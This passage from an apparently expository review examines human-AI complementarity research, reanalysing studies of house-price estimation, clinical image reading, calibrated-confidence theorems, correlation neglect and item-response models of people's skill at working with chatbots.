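The differences between runs are probably large enough to matter. The model's average score of 0.482 has a margin of error of 0.007 over 300 runs, which implies a standard deviation of up to about 0.06 for a single run. That is larger than the CE of 0.05.

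For swimwear, the bound of 60.5% is above the 50% that copying would produce, but the difference is modest for such a small sample. If all 21 assisted participants had copied the model, and each had an even chance of beating its average, 13 or more would have beaten it in about 19% of experiments.

The average CE_i is better evidence for swimwear. Lucky and unlucky runs cancel out in an average, so copying alone would give an average CE_i of zero or less. The estimate is 0.048, and the true average may be higher because luck in the solo scores pushes the estimate down. But the interval only just excludes zero, and swimwear was one of three products. The average over all three is 0.019, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.005 to 0.044 if we treat the products as independent.

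The AI baseline for swimwear could also have been stronger. In the classroom, the model saw the formula's order and then chose its own. Baek and colleagues compared this arrangement with the reverse, in which the model forecasts demand and the formula calculates the order, on 200 clothing products with no people involved. When orders arrived at once, as they did for the swimwear, the reverse arrangement scored about 0.77 on average and the classroom arrangement 0.74. If the same difference applied to the classroom swimwear, it would remove about half of the average individual gain of 0.048.

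None of this undermines the theorem or the CE, since both the bootstrap and the comparison with the model alone strongly support an average gain for the group. Some participants probably also beat both baselines on swimwear, at least against the AI they worked with, but it is uncertain how many. The results for the blazer and trousers are compatible with nobody having truly gained. The claim that at least 30% to 60% of people benefited is therefore too strong.

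Two further analyses of the same data could help. Theorem 1 allows for a margin, δ, but Baek and colleagues report the bound only for a margin of zero. If they set δ at 0.12, twice the estimated standard deviation of a single run, few people could exceed it just by copying a lucky run. The game also recorded every order, so they could check whether the participants with the highest assisted scores had changed the model's recommendations, and whether those changes raised profit.

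## How one person can beat both baselines, case by case

To see how any one person gained, researchers have to check who was right about each case, because a lower bound on how many people gained does not show this.

In Hemmer and colleagues' 25-case example, the AI gets 13 cases wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including five that both get wrong. Only the person is right on eight cases, only the AI on ten, and both on two. Someone who always chose the right answer when either had it would get 20 cases right, compared with 12 for the AI alone and 10 for the person alone.

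### Choosing an answer and finding a new one

The AI is the better of the two, so its 13 errors are the ones to remove. Eight can be removed by choosing the person's answer, which is already right. The other five require an answer that neither the person nor the AI had.

How a person and an AI could reach a better answer than either gave alone depends on the kind of question. On a yes-or-no question, the person would have to reject an answer that both gave. With three or more options, the two can give different wrong answers and the person can then choose another. Hemmer and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI whose output is "no cancer". The radiologist looks at the region that drove the AI's output, considers the patient's history, and correctly concludes that the tumour is benign. With numerical estimates, averaging the two can be enough. If a house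 is worth $620,000, the person guesses $500,000 and the AI estimates $700,000, the average is $600,000, which is closer than either estimate.

Hemmer and colleagues tested both kinds of gain in two human-first experiments. In one, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI was trained on the location, size and number of rooms of thousands of houses, but not on photographs. Only about half of the participants saw a photograph of each house.

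In the other experiment, 144 people identified the objects in 15 distorted pictures, choosing from 16 categories. About half worked with an ordinary image classifier, and the rest with a "complementary" one trained to do well on pictures that people find hard. The researchers selected the pictures so that each classifier got four of the 15 wrong.

| | Houses, no photo | Houses, photo | Pictures, ordinary AI | Pictures, complementary AI |
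|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Average error, AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Average error, person with AI | $160,095 | $148,009 | 24.7% | 14.6% |
| CE | $2,985 | $15,071 | 1.9 points | 12.1 points |
| Gain available from good choices | $42,995 | $61,970 | 6.4 points | 24.8 points |
| Share of that gain realized | 34% | 45% | 58% | 89% |

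The CE for houses without a photograph could easily be due to chance, while the other three are statistically significant. The photograph raised the gain available from good choices by 44%, and participants also realized a larger share of it. Hemmer and colleagues had thought they might realize a smaller share, since people who know something the AI doesn't might dismiss its advice altogether.

In the picture task, the gain came from pictures that the AI got wrong and people got right. The ordinary AI made four errors, mostly on pictures that people also got wrong, so the average participant had the right answer to only about one of them. The complementary AI also made four errors, but the average participant had the right answer to 3.7 of them and kept it on 3.3. Participants lost a net 1.5 pictures elsewhere, so they gained 1.8 pictures out of 15 over the AI alone, or 12 percentage points.

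Hemmer and colleagues count those 1.5 pictures as a negative "collaborative" effect, which they found in all four conditions. The label is misleading because, when the AI is the better baseline, their formula counts any final answer worse than the AI's as a collaborative loss, including when a person keeps a wrong first answer although the AI was right. So the negative figures don't mean that people and AIs came up with bad answers together. Real discoveries were rare, but on three of the houses, the final estimates were on average more accurate than both the participants' own estimates and the AI's.

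All four CEs use the AI as everyone's baseline, so selection could account for part of them. In the picture task, the reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 10 points in solo error rates, which gives a baseline gap of roughly 2.5 points under the formula. That is more than the effect with the ordinary AI, but only a fifth of the effect with the complementary one. Participants who worked with the complementary AI probably beat the better of their two baselines by 9 or 10 points on average, though the researchers had picked the pictures to make this possible. For houses with a photograph, the same calculation gives a gap of about $8,000, roughly half of the CE.

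### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner and colleagues apply the same kind of case-by-case analysis to yes-or-no decisions. In a human-first experiment, the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight reliance patterns. The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the clinical studies they analysed. In one, radiologists looked for knee lesions on MRI scans, and in the other, clinicians judged the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, from endoscopy videos.

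| First answer | AI | Final answer | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | kept a shared right answer | 947 | 2,933 |
| right | right | wrong | abandoned a shared right answer | 11 | 15 |
| right | wrong | right | rightly overrode the AI | 202 | 494 |
| right | wrong | wrong | wrongly switched to the AI | 21 | 141 |
| wrong | right | right | rightly switched to the AI | 46 | 174 |
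| wrong | right | wrong | wrongly overrode the AI | 238 | 345 |
| wrong | wrong | right | abandoned a shared wrong answer | 1 | 52 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | kept a shared wrong answer | 82 | 182 |

We can learn about reliance only from the four rows where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when the two answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just thought the same.

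To compare the final answers with the AI's, we can ignore every row in which both were right or both were wrong. The comparison with the first answers works the same way. This leaves:

lead over the AI = (right overrides − wrong overrides) + (shared wrong answers abandoned − shared right answers abandoned)

lead over the person = (right switches − wrong switches) + (shared wrong answers abandoned − shared right answers abandoned)

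Synergy means that both leads are positive. If people always keep an answer that they and the AI agree on, the last bracket is zero in both formulas. Synergy then requires that overrides and switches each be right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, and prove that together they are necessary and sufficient for synergy. If the AI is more accurate than the person, checking the overrides is enough, because a final score above the AI's is also above the person's.

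In the knee study, radiologists achieved augmentation without synergy, improving on their own first answers but doing worse than the AI. They rightly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly 238 times, which put them 36 cases behind it. They also abandoned 11 right answers and one wrong answer that they had shared with the AI, losing another 10 cases. In total, they finished 46 cases behind the AI out of 1,548, or 3 points. Their switches to the AI's answer were right 46 times and wrong 21 times, a gain of 25 cases. After subtracting the 10 lost on shared answers, they finished 15 cases ahead of their own first answers.

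In the colitis study, clinicians' overrides of the AI were right 494 times and wrong 345 times. Clinicians also gained 37 cases by abandoning answers they shared with the AI, so they finished 186 cases ahead of it. They were more accurate than the AI to begin with, so improving on their own first answers was the harder test. They did so by 70 cases out of 4,336, or about 1.6 points. Overrides contributed nothing to this gain. Switches to the AI's answer added 33 cases (174 right, 141 wrong), and abandoned shared answers added the other 37.

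This makes the colitis result weaker evidence than it first appears. If the chance of being right were even, a split at least as uneven as 174 to 141 would occur about 7% of the time, even with independent cases. Also, a clinician who drops an answer that the AI has just confirmed is hardly following its advice. A second look at the video could explain those 37 cases just as well.

### Three successes in seven studies

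Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven studies. The studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a real AI, and the other five used a simulated one.

| Study | Alone | AI | With AI | Overrides, right–wrong | Switches, right–wrong | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202–238 | 46–21 | no |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71–102 | 71–12 | no |
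| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410–649 | 376–75 | no |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336–350 | 184–61 | no |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494–345 | 174–141 | yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954–251 | 827–540 | yes |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45–9 | 38–5 | yes |

The spinal study had the largest gain, about 9 points, although its seven orthopaedists abandoned more shared right answers (16) than shared wrong ones (10). Their overrides and switches were good enough to make up for this. The study is also the smallest, with only 12 X-rays. Seven people reading 12 images once would produce 84 cases, but the published total is 288. The totals for the knee and ECG studies are also too high, so some of the counts may combine several readings of the same image.

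In the four failures, clinicians seem to have rejected the AI's advice too often. They rejected its answer in 59% to 84% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but gave up a right answer in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, attribute the failures to the opposite problem, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it.

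*Beyond AI advice* provides a way to describe such failures. It treats advice-taking as signal detection, the problem of telling a real signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person takes when their own answer is wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they take when their own answer is right. People can fail because they take too little advice overall, which lowers both rates, or because they can't tell right advice from wrong, which brings the two rates close together.

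The knee radiologists had both problems, with a hit rate of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 9%. In the colitis study, the rates were 34% and 22%. Signal detection usually measures discrimination with d′, which is zero for someone who takes right and wrong advice equally often. It was about 0.3 in both studies, so the colitis clinicians were no better than the knee radiologists at judging the AI's advice. But they started from a better position, because they were right in 55% of their disagreements with the AI, compared with 44% for the knee radiologists. In the ECG, bleeding and inflammation studies, d′ was higher, between 0.6 and 0.8, but none of them showed synergy.

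Synergy is therefore a poor test of how well people choose. It also differs from appropriate reliance, which researchers define as taking right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than taking it. The colitis clinicians achieved synergy without appropriate reliance, since they rejected right advice 345 times and took it 174 times. A person can also rely on an AI appropriately and still do worse than the AI. Suppose the two disagree on 100 cases and the AI is right on 90 of them. The person takes the AI's advice in 60 of those 90 cases and rejects it in seven of the other ten. This meets the definition of appropriate reliance, but the person is right in only seven of the 37 cases where they override the AI.

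Simply following more of an AI's advice moves people's accuracy towards the AI's but not past it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Across the experiment, people who went against the AI were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. In the condition where people relied on the AI least, they followed right advice on 50.8% of trials and rightly overrode the AI on 10.9%, for an accuracy of 61.7%. In the condition where they relied on it most, those shares were 58.0% and 8.9%, for an accuracy of 66.9%, still well below the AI's 75%. The presentation made no detectable difference to how well people told right advice from wrong.

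### What pooled counts cannot rule out

The clinical studies are also limited because Campagner and colleagues add up the patterns of all the clinicians in a study, and the selection effect can produce the same totals as real synergy within individuals.

Suppose two doctors each read 100 scans with an AI that is right on 70. One doctor is right on 84 scans alone and ignores the AI. The other is right on 56 alone and always follows it. Compare them with two equally skilled doctors who each choose well in some of their disagreements with the AI:

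| | Overrides, right–wrong | Switches, right–wrong | Solo | AI | Assisted | CE_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong doctor, ignores the AI | 24–10 | 0–0 | 84 | 70 | 84 | 0 |
| Weak doctor, follows the AI | 0–0 | 30–16 | 56 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Both together | 24–10 | 30–16 | 70 | 70 | 77 | – |
| Each of two equal doctors | 12–5 | 15–8 | 70 | 70 | 77 | 7 |

Doubling the last row gives exactly the counts for the unequal pair. Overrides and switches are both right more often than wrong, and assisted accuracy is 77%, compared with 70% for either baseline. Yet neither doctor in the unequal pair beats their two baselines by 7 points, as both doctors in the other pair do.

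The theorem holds for any set of cases, including one person's. But to rule out selection, researchers have to count the patterns separately for each clinician, which takes many disagreements. If each colitis clinician rated all 30 videos, about 145 clinicians took part, and they averaged six overrides and two switches each. That is too few to tell whether a particular clinician chose well. In the colorectal study, the 21 endoscopists each watched about 504 clips and averaged 57 overrides and 65 switches, enough for at least a rough answer about each of them.

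### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that settling a disagreement by trusting whoever is more confident can backfire, even when both sides' confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Peng and colleagues assume that the person and the AI are both calibrated. If a calibrated doctor gives many patients an 80% chance of having a disease, then 80% of those patients have it. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns the person's and the AI's probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident side. Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two sides, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than synergy. They prove that the only reliable strategies always follow the same side, except possibly when the other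 side is completely certain.

An example with 34 patients, based on the construction in their proof, shows what goes wrong:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 40% | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| 100% | 80% | 12 | 12 |
| 40% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 40% | 2 | 2 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives 15 patients an 80% chance of having the disease, and 12 of them have it. The doctor gives another five patients a 40% chance, and two of them have it. The same holds for the AI. If each diagnoses the disease whenever its estimate is above 50%, each makes five errors, because it wrongly diagnoses the three healthy patients at 80% and misses the two ill ones at 40%.

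Now suppose they follow whichever estimate is further from 50%. For the six patients in the top two rows, that is 80% rather than 40%, so the diagnosis is "ill", but all six are healthy. The pair makes six errors, one more than either makes alone. Averaging the estimates gives 60% for these patients and leads to the same six errors.

The estimate of 80% is right on average but badly wrong when the other side's estimate is 40%. This can happen because each side's calibration is measured on its own estimates, not on combinations of the two. Someone who had learned that patients are healthy when one side says 80% and the other says 40% could diagnose all 34 correctly from the same numbers. To learn this, a doctor needs to find out what happened to the patients on whom they and the AI disagreed. Most of the experiments in the 2024 review gave participants no chance to do that.

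Complete certainty is the exception because no information from the other side could change it. This suggests a modest division of labour, in which one side decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. But feeling certain is not enough, because even an estimate of 95% can be far off once we take the other side's estimate into account.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of synergy, but averaging may still work well on many real sets of cases. The theorem applies only to yes-or-no questions scored by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging is never worse than the worse side. A radiologist also sees the scan as well as the two numbers, so they can let the choice depend on the case. Campagner and colleagues rely on this in their framework, but they describe the theorem too narrowly. They say it covers rules that use only each side's overall accuracy, when it covers rules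 that use each side's confidence in every case.

People have trouble rejecting wrong answers even on questions where the AI is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly and 76 incorrectly. Assistance that showed people the AI's leading answers made them considerably more accurate on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the others.

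### Information that people leave unused

Choosing well can only help if each side knows something that the other's answers don't already reflect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much there is to gain:

value added by the AI = best possible score using the person's answers and the AI's predictions − best possible score using the person's answers alone

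"Best possible" refers to an ideal decision-maker who knows how answers, predictions and outcomes are related, which the calibrated doctor did not know. Swapping the roles of person and AI gives the value the person adds.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people who each estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six facts and the other used only the four clear ones. Added noise kept the six-fact AI from being more accurate, so both were off by about 14% on average. But the information that the six-fact AI's predictions added to people's own guesses could have reduced error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI.

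People benefited only slightly more from the better-informed AI, which reduced their average error by 6.2 points, compared with 6.0 for the other. These reductions can exceed the value added because an ideal decision-maker would already have corrected some of the errors in people's first guesses. A new kind of explanation highlighted the facts through which the AI's prediction added most to typical human guesses. With this explanation, the better-informed AI reduced errors by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 with a standard explanation and 6.0 with none. All of these figures measure augmentation, not synergy.

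The loss is starker in a second dataset, in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. Guo and colleagues set the value of all the available information at 100%, counting the AI's predictions, people's own judgements and seven visible features of each video. The AI's predictions alone carried about 65% of that value, and people's unaided judgements about 15%. The judgements people made after seeing the AI's predictions carried only about 30%, less than half the value of the predictions alone.

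### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse advice by treating it as independent of what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* focuses on this error, which economists call correlation neglect, and cites experiments on financial decisions and on radiologists as evidence that people make it.

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the odds of disease rise 70-fold (70% ÷ 1%), from about 0.001 to about 0.07, a probability of 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the odds rise another 70-fold, to about 4.9, a probability of 83%.

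The paper uses these figures to show how valuable independent advice can be. But suppose the doctor and the AI both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, so they always flag the same patients. The AI's flag then adds nothing, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flag as a second opinion believes it is 83% and starts treatment. Of every 100 patients treated this way, about 93 are healthy. The AI has made the doctor's decisions worse, even though it is just as accurate as in the independent case.

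Most real cases fall between these extremes. In the paper's model, the person and the AI each estimate a quantity from many small clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A measure how much general background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues each reveal. For someone who ignores the overlap, the expected squared error with the AI's help is:

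error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

With all three precisions equal to 1, the person alone and the AI alone each have an error of 0.50. Together, their error is 0.33 if they share no clues and 0.47 if 60% of their clues overlap. In this example, synergy disappears once the overlap passes 75%, and at 80% the combined error is 0.51, worse than either alone. A person who allowed for the overlap would still get 0.47 at 80%.

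The model also implies that a weak AI can increase a person's error where a strong one would reduce it. If the overlap is below 50%, any AI reduces the error. Above 50%, a weak AI increases it, because the person double-counts old clues and gets few new ones. A better AI doesn't necessarily have a smaller overlap, since collecting more clues from the same records adds familiar and unfamiliar ones in roughly fixed proportions. Giving people clues that the AI lacks, like the photographs in the house-price experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, doesn't change the overlap either, but it makes their own estimates more precise. The size of the overlap in any real clinic or office is still unknown, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

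## Skill at working with an AI as a separate ability

Measuring one person's skill by counting their right and wrong overrides of the AI requires many disagreements, and most experiments are too short to produce enough. If many people answer overlapping sets of cases, a statistical model can extract more information from short tests by jointly estimating the difficulty of each case and each person's ability alone and with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used such a model in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* and concluded that working well with an AI is a different ability from solving problems alone.

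### Separating ability from difficulty

Psychologists developed item response theory to distinguish a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the test, as *AI Measurement Science* recounts. In its simplest form, ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters:

chance that person i gets case j right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b_j − θ_i))

Here θ_i is the person's ability and b_j is the difficulty of the case. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The formula is simpler in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

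log-odds of a right answer = θ_i − b_j

Suppose Ana and Ben each get 60% of their questions right, but the average person gets 40% of Ana's questions right and 80% of Ben's. If we set the average person's ability to zero, Ana's questions have a difficulty of about 0.4 and Ben's about −1.4. Ana's ability is then about 0.8 and Ben's about −1. On questions that the average person gets right half the time, the model predicts 69% for Ana and 27% for Ben.

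The same correction helps when one person's solo and assisted scores come from different cases. Other people's answers show which set of cases was harder, so the model can adjust for the difference.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already brought item response theory to the study of how people see AI. Riedl and Weidmann use it to give each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with an AI (κ). A simplified version of their model is:

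log-odds that person i is right alone = θ_i − b_j

log-odds that person i is right with AI m = κ_i + g_m − b_j

The term g_m is the benefit that the average person gets from AI m. For example, two people who both have a θ of 0 each have a 38% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5 alone. With an AI whose g is 1, the chance rises to 62% for the person whose κ is 0 and 79% for the person whose κ is 0.8.

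κ partly reflects what a person already knows, and the AI alone might do better than even a high-κ person working with it, so a high κ is not evidence of synergy. To test for synergy, a researcher would use the model to predict a person's solo and assisted scores on a set of cases, then compare the assisted score with both the person's solo score and the AI's.

### How partial pooling steadies the estimates

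The simple formula fails for someone who gets three out of three questions right, because the ability that best fits those answers is infinite. Partial pooling avoids this by applying the earlier correction for luck to all the ability estimates at once. The model assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, estimates the curve's width from everyone's answers, and pulls each person's estimate towards the middle.

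If abilities have a standard deviation of 1 and the questions are of average difficulty, the most likely ability after three right answers out of three is about 0.9, which gives a 71% chance of getting an average question right. After nine out of nine, the most likely ability is about 1.6, and the chance is 83%.

If people who do well alone tend to do well with the AI, the model can also use a person's assisted answers to help estimate their solo ability, and vice versa.

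But pooling can't replace missing data. With the same standard deviation of 1, a person's own answers get a weight of at most n ÷ (n + 4), where n is the number of answers. The maximum is 43% for three answers and 69% for nine, so an estimate from three answers mostly reflects the group. These models are much better at showing how abilities vary across a population than at identifying who has them.

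### The 667 participants and their questions

Riedl and Weidmann fitted their model to existing data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with and without a chatbot. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both released in 2024 and much weaker than current systems. The data very probably come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which has matching subjects, chatbots and scores.

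Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test for language models. Each participant worked on one subject with one chatbot, answering three questions alone and nine with the chatbot's help. For those nine, half of the participants went straight to the chatbot and half first answered each question alone. Participants earned 10 cents for each right answer. They could not copy and paste the questions, so they had to ask the chatbot in their own words.

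The questions each person answered alone were chosen at random, so some people answered the same questions alone that others answered with AI assistance. This overlap lets the model estimate θ and κ on the same scale.

A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with a chatbot, predicted answers not used to fit it considerably better than a model with one ability. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report a difference in predictive score of 50.9, five times its standard error. The two abilities may still be related, since the comparison shows only that knowing how well people do alone isn't enough to predict how well they do with a chatbot.

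### Gains over whom?

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23, after adjusting for question difficulty and user ability. They call these gains synergy, but the figures measure augmentation because the comparison is with people working alone.

We need the AI scores to check for synergy. Northeastern University's news report on the study, *Want to get better at using AI?*, gives 56% for people alone, 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. By these scores, people seem to achieve synergy with both chatbots, most impressively with Llama.

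However, the two AI scores match a test in which Chang and colleagues made the chatbots answer with a single letter, without working anything out, whereas participants in the experiment got full written replies. Chang and colleagues also ran a second test, in which the chatbots received the question and the options and could answer freely. This is the fairer baseline because it shows what someone would score by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. The table gives averages over all 396 questions, calculated from their results for each subject.

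| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, one letter only | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free answer | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |
| People who answered first, then used the AI | 78% | 73% |

With GPT-4o, people scored about 20 points higher than they did alone but 9 points lower than GPT-4o alone. Even Riedl and Weidmann's larger estimate of 29 points would not close the gap, since it would raise 56% only to 85%. GPT-4o therefore produced a large augmentation but no synergy for the group. The average CE_i must also be negative, because it can't exceed CE, which is negative.

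With Llama, the group's CE is about 5 points for people who went straight to the chatbot and 9 for those who answered first. But much of this comes from averaging over subjects. People alone were far better than Llama at moral reasoning (79% against 49%), while Llama was better at physics (62% against 46%) and mathematics. If the baseline is whichever of the two did better in each subject, its average rises from 64% to 70%. People with Llama scored 1 point below that baseline if they went straight to the chatbot and 2 points above it if they answered first, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

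These last two figures are also upper limits on the average CE_i, because each participant worked on a single subject and the average CE_i can't exceed CE within any subject. So the data show synergy with Llama for the group but not for the average individual. Some people may have beaten both baselines, but a score from nine assisted questions, with a standard error of about 15 points, is too imprecise to identify them.

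The published gains are also larger than the raw gains, which are about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9 to 12 for Llama. A gain in log-odds adds the most percentage points on questions that people get right about half the time, and fewer on very easy or very hard ones. If the published figures describe a typical question, this could explain part of the difference.

### Inferring what the chatbot needs to be told

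Riedl and Weidmann suggest that theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know, believe or want, helps explain why some people do better with a chatbot than their solo ability would predict. Participants who were better at inferring and adapting to others' perspectives did better with the chatbot but not when working alone. The quality of the chatbot's replies also varied with how much perspective-taking the same person showed from moment to moment.

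Examples from Northeastern University show both extremes of skill at working with an AI. Some participants opened by asking for help with "this question" but never supplied the question. Others said they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old.

The conversations suggest why this would matter. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a participant using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of them, the participant's first real message was not a close rephrasing of the question, and participants often left out information that the problem required. Many of the errors therefore arose before the participant had any good advice to accept or reject. The reliance patterns in the previous section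 can't show this kind of failure, because they cover only what people do once the AI has answered.

The evidence for theory of mind itself is weaker. Nobody trained some participants in perspective-taking and compared them with the rest, so another trait could explain the link. Chang and colleagues did not test participants' social skills, so if the analysis used their data, any measure of theory of mind has to come from what participants typed. A full description of a problem could then raise both a person's theory of mind score and the quality of the AI's reply. The link within individuals rules out stable differences such as education, but some questions may be easier to explain than others.

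The lack of a link with solo performance is also uncertain. Participants who went straight to the chatbot answered only three scored questions alone, which makes their solo scores noisy, so a real but modest relationship would be easy to miss.

### Is it more than delegation?

A sceptic could say that people with a high κ are just those who hand the question over and accept the reply. Riedl and Rosas argue against this using partial information decomposition, a way of dividing up what two sources reveal about an outcome:

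total information = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, such as the temperature shown by two thermometers in the same room. Synergistic information is available only from both sources together. Suppose two people each toss a coin and win if the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the result, but seeing both reveals it, so all the information about the result is synergistic.

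Riedl and Rosas treat the person and the AI as the two sources, and what the person and the AI produce together as the outcome. They then try to rule out the first three terms, so that whatever remains must be synergistic.

A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with an AI, predicted scores in both settings better than a model with a single ability. This suggests that a person's own knowledge does not fully explain their assisted results. People also improved on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.

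If people were only delegating, the information would come from the AI alone. To rule this out, Riedl and Rosas look at questions the AI could not solve alone, where copying its answers should not help. People still did better on these questions with the AI than without it, by 0.80 (95% interval 0.59 to 1.01). If this is in log-odds, as is usual in such models, it would raise a 30% chance of being right to 49%. Someone who only copied would gain only on questions the AI could solve, but the people who gained most on those questions also tended to gain most on the ones it could not solve, with a correlation of 0.80 (0.53 to 0.96).

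Redundancy, as they define it, can't exceed the information that the less informative source provides, so it should be close to zero on questions that are hard for people. People switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 31% to 38% of the hardest questions, compared with 17% to 19% of the easiest. This contrast is weak evidence, however, because people have more wrong answers to correct on hard questions.

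The strength of the case against delegation depends on what "could not solve alone" means, and Riedl and Rosas do not say which test they used. If they used the single-letter test, the AI could have solved many of these questions once it was able to write out its reasoning. People could then have gained on both kinds of question by copying its answers, which would also explain the correlation.

The stricter test doesn't fully solve the problem. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a right answer to questions the chatbot got right less than 10% of the time, even when it could answer freely. In nearly half of these conversations (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the chatbot had given the participant the right answer. The participant's wording may have drawn it out, which would be a real contribution, but the participant could still have simply copied it at the end. In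 the other conversations, participants reached the right answer without getting it from the chatbot, which simple delegation can't explain.

The formal argument also has a gap. If the AI's part in the decomposition is whether it solves a question alone, this source never varies, because the AI always fails the selected questions. A source that never varies carries no information, alone or in combination, so the synergistic term would also be zero. If the AI's part is instead what it wrote in the conversation, the source does vary, but failing to solve a question alone doesn't show that the AI's replies were uninformative. Riedl and Rosas present the argument as a way of mapping behavioural results onto the framework, and they note that the original study also calculated a decomposition directly and found positive synergistic information. That calculation supports their conclusion better than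 the elimination argument does.

Even with a positive synergistic term, people working with an AI could score below the AI alone. Suppose GPT-4o alone gets 87 of 100 questions right. With its help, people solve five of the 13 it gets wrong, including some they could not have solved alone. But they also miss 14 of the 87 it gets right, because they describe the problem badly or reject good advice. They finish with 78, nine fewer than if they had just pasted in the questions. CE shows whether the gains from collaboration outweigh such losses, while the synergistic term shows only whether the collaboration achieved something that neither could alone.

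### When the AI's confidence is informative

How well a person works with an AI also depends on the AI. *Beyond Accuracy*, the experiment with coloured dots mentioned earlier, varied how well the AI's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It randomly assigned each of 110 people to one of five AIs, with 21 to 23 people per AI.

Participants watched a three-second animation with 150 dots in one colour and 100 in each of three others. They judged which colour was most common and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own. They were told the correct answer after each of the 100 trials, so they could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was.

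The researchers measured how informative the confidence was with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| AI accuracy | AUC | People before advice | People after advice | CE |
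|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 1 point |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 3 points |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 7 points |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 12 points |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 21 points |

The AI in the last row was less accurate than the others and slightly less accurate than the people it advised. Even so, those people did significantly better with it than other participants did with any of the first three AIs. They came close to the score of about 81% that someone would get by taking every right answer from this AI and otherwise keeping their own, if the person's errors and the AI's were independent.

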